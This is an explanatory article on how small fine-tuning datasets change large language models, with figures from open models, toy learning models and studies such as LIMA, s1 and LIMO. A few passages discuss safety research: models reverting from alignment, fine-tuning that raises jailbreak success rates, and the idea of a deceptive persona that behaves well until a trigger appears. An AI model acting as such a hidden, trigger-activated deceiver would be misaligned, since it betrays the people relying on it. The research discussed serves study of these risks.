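# The size gap between pretraining and fine-tuning data, and how much a small dataset can change a large language model

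## How large the two datasets are, and why the gap seems to matter

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers usually train one in two stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the network learns to predict a very large body of web pages, scientific papers and computer code. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a much smaller set chosen for a purpose, such as sample conversations or worked mathematics problems. The second set can be thousands or even millions of times smaller than the first. Experiments show that small sets can alter a model's behaviour widely, although the size gap seems to imply that they could change it only slightly. Experiments also show small sets failing to teach a model much that is new.

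### What happens in each stage

Both stages run on the same procedure. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network computes a probability for each token from the ones before it. The loss measures how poor those predictions are. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it),

the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. The unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 0.69 nats, and one to which it gave one in a hundred costs 4.6.

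Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that determine its output. For each batch of text, a standard calculation finds the direction in which a small change to all the weights would reduce the loss on that batch. A gradient step moves the weights in that direction, and the learning rate sets how far. The process then repeats with the next batch. One run through the whole dataset is called a pass, or epoch. Pretraining seldom makes many passes over its data, while fine-tuning commonly makes several.

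Supervised fine-tuning uses the same training procedure on different text. Each example pairs a request with a good reply, and developers normally compute the loss only on the reply. Nothing in the procedure marks a fine-tuning token as more or less important than a pretraining token.

Reinforcement learning often comes afterwards. The model writes its own answers to a set of problems, and a program or a second model scores them. Gradient steps then make the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

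### The sizes in recent models

The makers of the strongest models mostly don't disclose their data; *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) calls the training data and methods behind the leading proprietary releases opaque. Exact figures therefore come from open projects. Two of the best documented are the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, described stage by stage in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), and a three-billion-parameter model whose training recipe appears in *SmolLM3* (Hugging Face, 2025). The step counts and ratios below were calculated by dividing figures from these two projects.

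| | Olmo 3 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 5.93 trillion | 11.2 trillion |
| Tokens per gradient step | 4.2 million | 2.36 million |
| Pretraining steps | about 1.4 million | about 4.7 million |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| Intermediate training | 100 billion tokens, then 50 billion with long documents | 100 billion tokens in longer sequences, then 35 billion of reasoning, four passes |
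| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.4 billion tokens (direct answers) or 45.4 billion (written-out reasoning), two passes | 1.8 billion tokens, four passes |
| Fine-tuning tokens to pretraining tokens | 1 to 1,700, or 1 to 130 | 1 to 6,200 |

Newer open models look much the same. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on about six trillion tokens and then reused the Olmo 3 fine-tuning recipe. The Instella-MoE model of September 2026 was trained on 7.1 trillion. Merrill and colleagues also mention models of the same hybrid type trained on as many as 36 trillion.

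The last row of the table gives the size ratio, the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens. The ratio is one part in hundreds or thousands for a developer's full fine-tuning run, and one part in millions for small experiments and for the many users who adapt a finished model to their own tasks. For instance, 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each contain 500,000 tokens. If the model was pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, the ratio is 5 × 10⁵ / 10¹³ = 5 × 10⁻⁸, or one part in twenty million, about the same as a second and a half in a year.

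### Counting in steps, computation and bits

The size of the gap depends a good deal on whether it is measured in tokens or gradient steps. The weights change once per step, however many tokens the batch contains. At Olmo 3's batch size, training on 10 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 million steps. The small run just described, with eight examples per batch and three passes over the data, takes 375. It is therefore one part in 6,400 of pretraining when measured in steps, compared with one part in twenty million when measured in tokens.

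Smaller batches and more passes narrow the gap further. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports fine-tuning Olmo 3 7B with one example per batch for 51,200 steps, 1/28 of the number used in its pretraining. The model scored 13% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, after one pass over 51,200 different examples, and 40% after sixteen passes over 3,200 examples. Anyone judging the two datasets by token count would have expected the larger one to produce the higher score.

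Steps also differ in size. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the direct-answer version of the 7B model at a learning rate of 0.00008, roughly a quarter of the pretraining peak but more than double the final pretraining rate of 0.00003. Other things equal, a fine-tuning step was therefore larger than one of the last pretraining steps.

The stages compare differently again when measured by computation. For the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, the main pretraining phase took 9.5 days on 512 chips and 35 days on 1,024, or about 40,700 chip-days. One supervised fine-tuning run took 36 hours on 256 chips, about 1% of that. But after the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for 21 more days on 224 chips, which added 4,700 chip-days, nearly 12% of the pretraining figure. Part of this time goes into generating answers, which doesn't change the model's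 weights. Even so, a stage with hardly any dataset in the ordinary sense can use a noticeable share of the total computation.

The gap is wider when measured in compressed bits than in tokens. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked how short a program can be and still reach a given score on a task, if the pretrained model it uses doesn't count toward its length. The program may contain a prompt, a set of added weights, or training examples on which it fine-tunes the model before using it. They compressed text with the model itself, so the better the model predicts a passage, the fewer bits the passage takes. On a test of school mathematics, the three pretrained models they used scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo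 3 to 72.2%. At their estimate of four bytes per token, that model's pretraining text was about 22 terabytes, roughly forty billion times the size of the program.

The comparison is uneven because one side is compressed bits and the other is raw text, and because the shortest programs in the study were mostly prompts, which change no weights. It still poses a problem for anyone who judges effect by size, since the smallest ratio here goes with one of the largest improvements.

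### Where one stage ends and the other begins

The ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining data is clear only if the two stages are separate, and many developers now add a stage between them, called mid-training. It uses tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, with a larger share of mathematics, code and reasoning than pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and samples of step-by-step thinking in theirs to prepare the model for later training. Hugging Face introduced such data even earlier, in the final phase of pretraining.

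The same dataset can even be fine-tuning data for one model and mid-training data for another. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a mid-training stage of about 100 billion tokens in which 46% of the mixture was the collection that the Olmo team had used to fine-tune its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of a different network design, pretraining took 100,000 steps and about 210 billion tokens. A second stage used another 100 billion tokens of instructions and responses, with the loss computed only on the responses. This stage is called mid-training, although it has the format of fine-tuning, and it is almost half the size of the pretraining.

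A finished commercial model may therefore have no single size ratio. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers start with a fixed model and fine-tune it on a small dataset whose contents they know.

### The argument from size

The inference from the ratio is seldom written out. Put as premises, it runs:

1. Every training token has a similar, very small influence on the final model.
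2. The influence of a dataset is the sum of the influences of its tokens.
3. Fine-tuning supplies a tiny fraction of all the tokens.
4. Therefore fine-tuning has a tiny fraction of the influence, and the fine-tuned model must behave almost exactly as the pretrained one did.

The third premise is simple arithmetic, at least for small experiments. The first is already doubtful. In the run of 1,000 examples, a batch holds about 4,000 tokens, against 4.2 million in Olmo 3's pretraining, so each token has roughly a thousand times as large a share in its gradient step. The run also repeats each token three times, and no later training stage undoes its effect. A low learning rate can offset some of this, but usually not a factor of a thousand. The second premise is doubtful because influences have directions as well as sizes. A thousand examples written in the same manner may all push the weights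 the same way, while trillions of tokens from varied sources push in many directions and partly cancel.

A freshly pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because questions on the web often come in lists. After a short fine-tuning run on sample conversations, the same model answers the question, keeps to the requested format, and stops when it has finished. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite earlier work in which 1,000 examples were enough to produce this change. To a user, the two models hardly seem related, but they would be nearly indistinguishable if the argument from size were right.

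The usual explanation for how such a small dataset can change a model so much is that the change is shallow. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability comes from pretraining, and later training mainly selects how the model uses them. Whether or not the hypothesis is right, "change" is too vague a term unless we specify whether we mean a change in the model's behavior or in its knowledge and ability.

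### Four kinds of change

Some changes are matters of style and format, such as a reply's length, layout and tone, and whether it ends. Their importance is easy to underrate. In the experiment with repeated data, the score rose from 13% to 40%, seemingly mostly because the model learned to finish its answers. It finished only 31% of its attempts after one pass through the data, and 99% after sixteen. The share of finished answers that were correct barely changed, from 43% to 41%. However, the questions it finished after one pass may have been the easier ones, so these figures could hide some real improvement.

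Dispositions are what a model tends to do across many situations, such as refusing dangerous requests, agreeing with whoever is speaking, or admitting uncertainty. They can appear in conversations that look nothing like the training examples, which makes them more consequential than style. It also makes them harder to measure, because researchers have to guess which situations to test.

The argument from size is most likely to hold for new facts and skills. If a fine-tuning dataset describes a person who does not appear in the pretraining text, the model has to learn the facts about that person from the new tokens.

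Finally, training can remove abilities. Hugging Face found that its model had become worse at handling very long documents and traced the loss to the reasoning stage of mid-training, which came to 140 billion tokens over four passes, a little over 1% of the pretraining total. The team recovered the ability by averaging the final weights with those of an earlier version in a nine-to-one ratio. Researchers use "forgetting" to mean a drop in performance on earlier material after training on new material, and it can happen without any of the other changes.

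### Elicitation and acquisition

The distinction between elicitation and acquisition applies across the first three kinds and matters more than any of them for the question of size. Elicitation is bringing out an ability or behaviour that pretraining already made possible. Acquisition is adding facts or skills that the pretrained model lacks. If fine-tuning mostly elicits, it is not puzzling that a small dataset can have a large effect, since the examples need only indicate which of the model's existing abilities to use. Acquisition should take more data, because the information itself has to come from the dataset. Developers plan with this distinction in mind. For example, Ettinger and colleagues say they designed their base model so that later training could easily elicit thinking, tool use and instruction following.

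The two are hard to tell apart because a model that fails a test before fine-tuning may have the ability and not show it. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) took snapshots of a one-billion-parameter model throughout pretraining and fine-tuned each on sets of 6,000 examples. On some tasks, such as MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the snapshots did not improve with more pretraining when tested without fine-tuning. Yet fine-tuning raised performance sharply at every snapshot, and later snapshots did better than earlier ones after the same fine-tuning, so pretraining had been adding something useful that the earlier scores didn't show. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference that the model did learn in pretraining, fine-tuning brought no gain.

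Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied fine-tuning and other methods to the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, once with its pretrained weights and once with random ones. The best result on school mathematics was 67.6% with the pretrained weights and 1.1% with the random ones, so the examples alone were not enough to produce the skill.

Neither experiment quite proves that the skill was there before fine-tuning. Pretraining might instead help a network learn faster, so that it can acquire a skill from a few thousand examples when a randomly initialized network could not. Elicitation and acquisition are probably two ends of a range, and a dataset of a given size can do far more when it elicits an existing skill than when it teaches a new one.

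## What theory predicts: data pooled together or learned in sequence

The argument from size assumes that a trained model reflects roughly an average over all its training text, with every token counting about equally. Some learners work that way, but others learn something very different from the same data. A few small worked examples show why.

### Pooling the data

Suppose that a habit, such as ending a reply with a question, appears in 1% of a billion pretraining cases. Fine-tuning adds 10,000 cases, and every one of them shows the habit. A learner that puts all the cases together and takes the overall frequency arrives at

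(10,000,000 + 10,000) / (1,000,000,000 + 10,000) ≈ 1.001%.

The fine-tuning had almost no effect, so the argument from size is correct for this learner. Raising the figure to 50% would take 980 million new cases, or 980 billion if the pretraining set held a trillion cases instead of a billion.

A program can compute the same average one case at a time. After case n, it moves its estimate by 1/n of the gap between the estimate and the newest case (counted as 1 if the habit appears and 0 if it doesn't). This update has the form of a gradient step with a learning rate of 1/n. After a billion cases the learning rate has fallen to one-billionth, so 10,000 more cases barely change the estimate. Training in sequence can therefore give the pooled answer, provided the learning rate keeps falling in inverse proportion to the amount of data already used. Developers of language models don't set it that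 way. The Olmo team, for instance, fine-tuned at more than double the learning rate used at the end of pretraining.

### Learning in sequence

Now take a model with a single weight, z, that gives the habit a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Pretraining has left p at 1%, so z = ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.6. On a case that shows the habit, the loss is −ln p, and a gradient step with learning rate η changes z to

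z + η(1 − p).

With η = 0.1, the early steps each add almost 0.1 to the log-odds. The probability passes 50% at step 56 and is about 55% after 60 steps. Progress then slows because 1 − p shrinks as the habit becomes more probable. Reaching 99% takes more than 1,000 steps.

This calculation doesn't include the number of pretraining cases. Pretraining matters only through the starting probability, p₀, and rather weakly. The number of steps needed to reach 50% is roughly (1 + ln(1/p₀))/η, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.1, a habit that starts at one in a million needs about 148 steps, less than three times as many as one that starts at 1%. The learning rate matters far more. At η = 0.001, getting from 1% to 50% takes about 5,600 steps.

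The values of η here are arbitrary, and the step counts don't carry over to a language model. The toy model's one weight also controls only one behaviour, while the weights in a real network each affect many. It therefore matters which other outputs change along with the one in the training examples. Linear regression is the simplest setting for working out which ones do.

### Why the weights move only in some directions

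Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analysed a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the features of its input. They fitted it to one dataset after another, each time running gradient descent on that dataset alone until the model matched it exactly. The model has enough spare weights that many settings fit any one dataset. Gradient descent finds the setting nearest to where it started:

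w₁ = w₀ + X⁺(y − Xw₀).

w₀ is the starting weights, each row of X is a new input, and y holds the new targets. The bracket contains the starting model's errors on the new examples. X⁺, the pseudoinverse of X, converts those errors into the shortest step from w₀ that corrects all of them.

Every gradient of the squared error is a sum of multiples of the new inputs, so fine-tuning can move the weights only within the span of those inputs. Suppose a model with two weights was pretrained on the input (1, 0) with target 2, which left the weights at (2, 0). Fine-tuning then supplies the input (1, 1) with target 4. The model outputs 2, which is 2 too low, and the smallest correction adds (1, 1) to the weights, making them (3, 1). The output on the old input rises from 2 to 3, which is forgetting. The output on the input (1, −1), which is at right angles to the new one, stays at 2. Training on both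 examples together would have produced the weights (2, 2), which fit both. These results would be the same if pretraining had repeated its single example a trillion times.

A small dataset limits how many directions the weights can move in, but not how far they move. A thousand examples can move them in at most a thousand independent directions out of billions, and the distance depends on how wrong the starting model is about the new data.

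The amount of forgetting depends on the angles between the span of the old inputs and the span of the new ones. Evron and colleagues proved that fitting a second dataset causes no forgetting of the first, whatever the targets, if and only if all these angles are 0° or 90°. Angles in between can cause forgetting, and the worst case is at 45°. With an unlucky sequence of many datasets, forgetting can come arbitrarily close to total. Returning to the old data reduces it. On a scale that runs up to 1, their formula puts the worst case for two datasets at 0.125 after the model has fitted each once and about 0.009 after it has fitted each ten times. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022) shows that forgetting also decreases in a related linear model as the number of parameters grows.

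Evron and colleagues assume that a single setting of the weights can fit all the datasets, which limits how much of this applies to fine-tuning. The assumption is reasonable when the new data adds to the old, but it fails when a developer wants a different response to the same input, such as a refusal where the pretrained model would have complied. The two datasets then contradict each other, and fitting the new one exactly means losing the old response, however many pretraining examples supported it.

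### Choosing among behaviours the model already has

Fine-tuning might also work by shifting a model between behaviours that pretraining has already given it. Suppose the pretraining text comes from two kinds of writer, one a thousand times as common as the other. Before any new evidence, the odds that a given text comes from the rarer kind are 1 to 1,000. Suppose also that each new example is four times as likely to come from the rarer kind as from the common one. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds by four, so after n examples they are

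4ⁿ / 1,000.

After five examples, the odds are 1,024 to 1,000 in favour of the rarer writer, slightly better than even. After ten, they are more than 1,000 to 1. If the odds had started at one in a million, it would have taken ten examples instead of five to reach an even chance.

Pooling is also a reasonable way to weigh evidence, but the two learners reach very different answers because they are answering different questions. The pooling learner estimates how common a habit is in one large population, and a billion cases have already made that estimate very precise. The choosing learner identifies which member of the population wrote the examples at hand. That takes evidence about the particular writer, beyond knowledge of the population, and a few distinctive examples can provide enough.

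The table compares the learners, all starting from a 1% probability. For the choosing learner, this is the probability of the rarer writer.

| New cases needed to go from 1% to 50% | Pretraining on 1 billion cases | Pretraining on 1 trillion cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 980 million | 980 billion |
| Learning in sequence, learning rate 0.1 | 56 | 56 |
| Choosing, examples four times likelier under the rarer behaviour | 4 | 4 |

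Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, developed the choosing learner into a theory of how a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. In their account, each pretraining document has a hidden concept, such as the usual order of facts in a biography, and the model must infer that concept to predict the document well. The model's prediction for a prompt is an average over concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt. For a wrong concept θ, n examples multiply its weight relative to the right one by exp(n·rₙ(θ)), where rₙ(θ) is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If rₙ(θ) settles at a negative value, this relative weight shrinks exponentially as n grows.

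Xie and colleagues proved that this happens when the concepts are distinct enough. They measure distinctness by KL divergence, which is how much one set of output probabilities differs from another. The divergence, summed over the tokens of an example, must exceed the error that arises because a prompt made of separate examples doesn't look like an ordinary document. The proof also assumes that pretraining covered the right concept. A concept that starts with zero probability stays at zero however many examples follow, so this kind of learning can explain elicitation but not acquisition.

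Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the proof does not by itself extend to fine-tuning. To look for a connection, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, pretrained small models on equal amounts of text from five artificial sources, then fine-tuned them on just one. They prompted the fine-tuned models with increasing numbers of examples and fitted a formula to the results. Some of its terms represent the prior probability of each source, and others represent how well the model has learned each source. Beyond a certain amount of fine-tuning, the prior shifted abruptly to the fine-tuned source, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. Smaller amounts strongly changed the prior but not how well the models had learned each source.

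That is how a choosing learner would behave. However, the smallest fine-tuning set was 1% as large as the data from five passes of pretraining, a far higher ratio than most people have when they fine-tune a finished model. Formulas with no Bayesian interpretation fitted the fine-tuned models slightly better, so the Bayesian formula's fit is weak evidence that the models weigh hypotheses in this way.

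Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the same idea to commercial assistants. In their view, pretraining produces a model that can imitate many characters, and later training narrows down which one the assistant is. The effect of an example depends on what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Wrong answers to medical questions are more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character than from a competent one, so training on them should make the assistant more malicious or sarcastic. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and they do not quantify it. If the account is roughly right, the number of examples matters less than how strongly each one favours one character over another.

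### The elasticity theorem

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue formally that dataset size does matter. Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend. They propose that aligned models have "elasticity", a tendency to return towards their pretrained behaviour when trained further, and derive it from the difference in size between the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets.

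Ji and colleagues start from the equivalence of prediction and compression, meaning that the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store that text. They therefore describe training as compressing datasets, and measure how well a model fits a dataset by the dataset's compression rate, which is its compressed length divided by its original length.

To calculate that rate, Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a "token tree". Every token is 0 or 1, so each response is a path from the root that turns left or right at each token. A node's weight is the share of responses that begin with the sequence leading to it, such as 01. A model can capture only the top d layers of the tree, and d grows with the size of the model. They cut the tree off there and compress what remains with a Huffman code, a standard method that gives shorter codes to more frequent items.

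When a model learns several datasets, each node in the combined tree has the weight

p(D) = Σ |Dᵢ| p(Dᵢ) / Σ |Dᵢ|,

where |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i and p(Dᵢ) is the node's weight in that dataset's own tree. This is the pooled average again, with the openings of responses in place of a single habit.

The theorem concerns three datasets: a large one, D₁, for pretraining; a smaller one, D₂, for alignment; and a still smaller one, D₃, for later fine-tuning. Let k = |D₁|/|D₂|, which is very large, and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, which is very small. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the compression rates for D₁ and D₂, normalised so that different datasets are comparable. The result is

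dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with both derivatives positive.

Θ means "of the same order as", so as the later dataset grows, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. If pretraining used a million times as much text as alignment, the fit to the alignment data changes roughly a million times as fast.

The derivation needs some strong assumptions:

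- The three datasets have no examples in common, and their distributions are statistically independent.
- The probabilities at the cut-off layer follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items are much more common than the rest, with the same parameters for every dataset. Ji and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their theory.
- The model has been trained on the union of D₁, D₂ and D₃.

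They illustrate the result with two springs joined end to end. A force F stretches both, and each extends in inverse proportion to its stiffness, so F = k₁Δl₁ = k₂Δl₂, where k₁ and k₂ are now the stiffnesses of the springs. Stiffness corresponds to the size of a dataset, and extension to the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset. The pretraining spring is very stiff and hardly stretches, while the weak alignment spring does nearly all the stretching.

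### Does the theorem describe fine-tuning?

The signs in the theorem are a problem even under its own assumptions. Ji and colleagues describe a smaller normalised rate as better compression, so they read the positive derivatives as a loss of fit to both datasets. But their formula subtracts the compression rate from a constant, so a larger normalised rate is better. Their proof also drops a term from the derivative for D₁ that is as large as the result they keep. With that term restored, the inverse proportion still holds, but as D₃ grows, the fit to the pretraining data gets slightly worse and the fit to the alignment data gets better, k times as fast. D₃ dilutes D₁, which is assumed to be unrelated to D₂, so the mixture becomes more even and predicts D₂ a little better.

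The larger objection is that the theorem treats the datasets as pooled. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss contains no term for the pretraining text. The size-weighted average would be appropriate if developers mixed all the pretraining data into every later stage. When they don't, the logistic model above is the closer comparison. In that model, the habit that pooling leaves at 1.001% reaches 55% in 60 steps and keeps rising. The alignment data is also absent from the last stage, so the theorem compares two datasets as if both were part of that stage, when neither is.

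The best reply is that the larger dataset may still exert its influence through the starting point. Linear regression supports part of this, because gradient descent stops at the nearest solution and keeps everything that pretraining put outside the span of the new inputs. One can also write down the condition under which the reply would rescue the theorem. Near the end of pretraining, the total loss on N pretraining cases rises by roughly

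½N(θ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ − θ₀)

as the weights θ move away from their pretrained values θ₀. The matrix H describes how steeply the average loss rises in each direction. Adding this term to the fine-tuning loss would approximate training on both datasets together, and it would act as a real spring whose stiffness is proportional to N. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the term out. For dataset size to matter without it, longer pretraining would have to change the starting point itself, for instance by making the model's outputs more sensitive to small changes in the weights. That is possible, and Ji and colleagues do report that models pretrained on more text revert faster, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

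A model could also revert quickly because alignment had not moved it far. If a short training run produced the aligned behaviour, another short run in roughly the opposite direction could remove it, even if the pretraining data exerted no pull. The spring analogy obscures this possibility. Springs joined end to end all carry the same force, and the stiffer one stretches less. The analogy therefore explains why the model's fit to one dataset would change more than its fit to another, but not why the model would revert.

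In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) nevertheless write that the pretraining distribution pulls on the model orders of magnitude more strongly than the alignment data. Their experiments show that the choice of fine-tuning examples also matters. They fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples chosen from 15,000, varying only the selection method. For one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, attacks designed to elicit harmful replies succeeded 2.1% of the time before fine-tuning. The success rate rose to 18.4% after fine-tuning on the examples that produced the largest gradients, and to 5.8% with examples whose gradients were near the median size. Both runs used the same amount of new data and started from the same pretrained model, so the size ratio cannot explain the difference.

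The large-gradient examples also left the model's outputs closer to those of the pretrained version, as elasticity would predict. But many of these examples called for very short answers, while the aligned model tended to write long ones, and that mismatch alone might explain the large gradients. Bach and colleagues checked whether the gradients pointed back towards the pretrained weights. In parts of the final layer, the large-gradient examples did so slightly more than the median ones, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 between gradient size and direction. They found no effect in the middle layers.

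### How far first-order models hold in real networks

The results for linear regression apply to a neural network as long as its weights stay close enough to where they started. In that region the network's output is approximately

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀),

where f₀ is the pretrained network and ∇f₀(x) records how its output on x responds to a small change in each weight. This first-order model is linear in the weights, with ∇f₀(x) in place of the input features. Two texts with nothing obvious in common can have similar gradients, and in that case training on one changes the output on the other.

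Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, bounded how far fine-tuning can carry the weights. For squared-error loss, they proved that after training time t

‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2 · Lip(f) · ‖f₀(X) − Y‖ · t.

Lip(f) is the greatest rate at which the outputs can change with the weights, and ‖f₀(X) − Y‖ is the pretrained model's error on the new data. The bound has no term for the size of the pretraining set. It also grows without limit as training continues, so it doesn't guarantee that the weights stay where the linear approximation is good. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues obtain that guarantee by adding a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², which pulls the weights back toward their starting values and replaces t in the bound with (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, which never exceeds 1/λ. The penalty acts as a spring, but the researcher sets its stiffness, λ,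 and it doesn't depend on the amount of pretraining data. If λ is too high, the model may learn the new task poorly.

Without such a penalty, whether the approximation holds has to be measured. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports its error on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, and relies on that error being small to estimate the result of fine-tuning on different combinations of tasks. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) put the approximation to a harder test by trying to predict which facts a model would forget. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, on models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they taught a model 320 invented facts, then trained it on 128 others for 40 steps of eight examples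 each. For 64 of the original facts, they tracked the margin, which is the difference in log-probability between the right answer and the strongest wrong one. A fact counts as forgotten when its margin falls below zero.

Before each run, Su and Zhang moved the weights slightly in eight directions and recorded how the margins changed. These measurements predicted the effects of other small movements very well, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. Yet all five predictions about forgetting that they had registered in advance failed. In the smallest model, they had checked the linear approximation for movements of up to 0.08, but forgetting a typical fact required a movement of about 1.4, some 18 times as far. In a 40-step run, which showed the model only 320 examples counting repeats, random variation in the gradients alone moved the weights about 0.77, well outside the range they had checked.

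The measurements were still useful for facts that were far from being forgotten. Su and Zhang calculated how much each fact's margin could shift because its response to small movements changed during the run, and compared this with the fact's distance from being forgotten. The model never forgot a fact when the possible shift was smaller than that distance, in 44,976 combinations of a fact and a test run. Only 31% of the facts met this condition. Most of the others were not forgotten either, but the first-order model could not show this in advance. These results come from plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, which is more commonly used to fine-tune language models, the margins stopped responding in proportion to the size of the initial movement after about ten steps.

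## How few examples are enough to bring out an ability

The simple learners described above needed between four and a few dozen examples to bring out a behaviour that pretraining had made possible. Experiments on real language models have mostly used about a thousand, a number that became well known through a 2023 paper.

### The thousand-example experiment

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the superficial alignment hypothesis its usual wording in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which formats to use when it talks to people. They reasoned that if this is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model, which an experiment could test.

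"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with replies, about 750,000 tokens. That is less than one-millionth of the pretraining data for any model pretrained on a trillion tokens or more. Three-quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The team wrote another 200 and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the replies were all written in the manner of a helpful assistant, so a large part of what they taught was consistent across examples.

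Training ran for 15 passes over the data at 32 examples per batch, or about 470 gradient steps. Zhou and colleagues then chose among versions saved between the fifth and tenth passes by looking at their replies to 50 other prompts. They couldn't choose by loss, because the loss on held-out text got worse while the replies got better.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's replies to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. It won or tied in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, then the strongest model available, and 65% of those with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. It also did better than the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues read 50 of the replies themselves and judged that 44 met the request, including 25 that were excellent.

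The paper's smaller tests give better evidence of how many examples are enough. LIMA's training set contained no conversations of more than one turn, and in 6 of 10 live chats the model failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. Adding 30 dialogues raised the share of excellent turns from 45% to 76% and reduced failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, making the dataset up to sixteen times larger didn't improve the grades that ChatGPT gave the replies. Filtering the answers for quality and style, while keeping the number of examples at 2,000, raised the grades by half a point on a six-point scale.

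All of these measures record how good a reply looks to a reader. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, an undated forum post, objects that Zhou and colleagues ran no benchmark tests and never defined what it means to tune a model "sufficiently". For example, LIMA answered 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and whether that is sufficient depends on how the model is used.

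The post also makes a theoretical argument. A pretrained model gives some probability to dishonest and harmful writers, because such people wrote part of the internet. A set of good replies fits an honest writer no better than a deceptive one who behaves well until some trigger appears. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, each example is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the odds between them don't change. This seems correct, but a million such examples would do no better than a thousand. The argument depends on what the examples contain, so it doesn't show that a small set is worse than a large one.

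### A thousand worked solutions

In early 2025 two groups tried the same approach on competition mathematics, where an answer's style doesn't affect whether it is correct. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem American exam for strong high-school students.

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning on each. They dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then drew 1,000 from the rest, spread over 50 subjects and weighted towards long solutions. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips. They also tried budget forcing, which changes no weights. When the model is about to stop reasoning, software blocks the stop marker and adds the word "Wait".

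In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with a pool of tens of millions of problems and kept 817 that even the best reasoning models often failed. They collected solutions from people and several models, and selected those that explained each step and included checks of the work.

| | s1 | LIMO |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples | 1,000 | 817 |
| AIME 2024, before and after | 26.7% → 50.0% (56.7% with budget forcing) | 16.5% → 57.1% |
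| MATH500 (competition problems), before and after | 84.0% → 92.6% | 79.4% → 94.8% |
| GPQA (hard science questions), before and after | 49.0% → 56.6% | 48.0% → 66.7% |

The two "before" scores on AIME differ by ten points, or three problems, even though they belong to the same model. Ye and colleagues tested it by averaging 16 attempts per problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues normally took its single most likely answer. Small differences on this exam therefore mean little. The 817-example model scored 44.6% on the 2025 AIME, according to the project's code repository, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO*. The 2024 score may have overstated the model's ability, or the newer exam may just have been harder.

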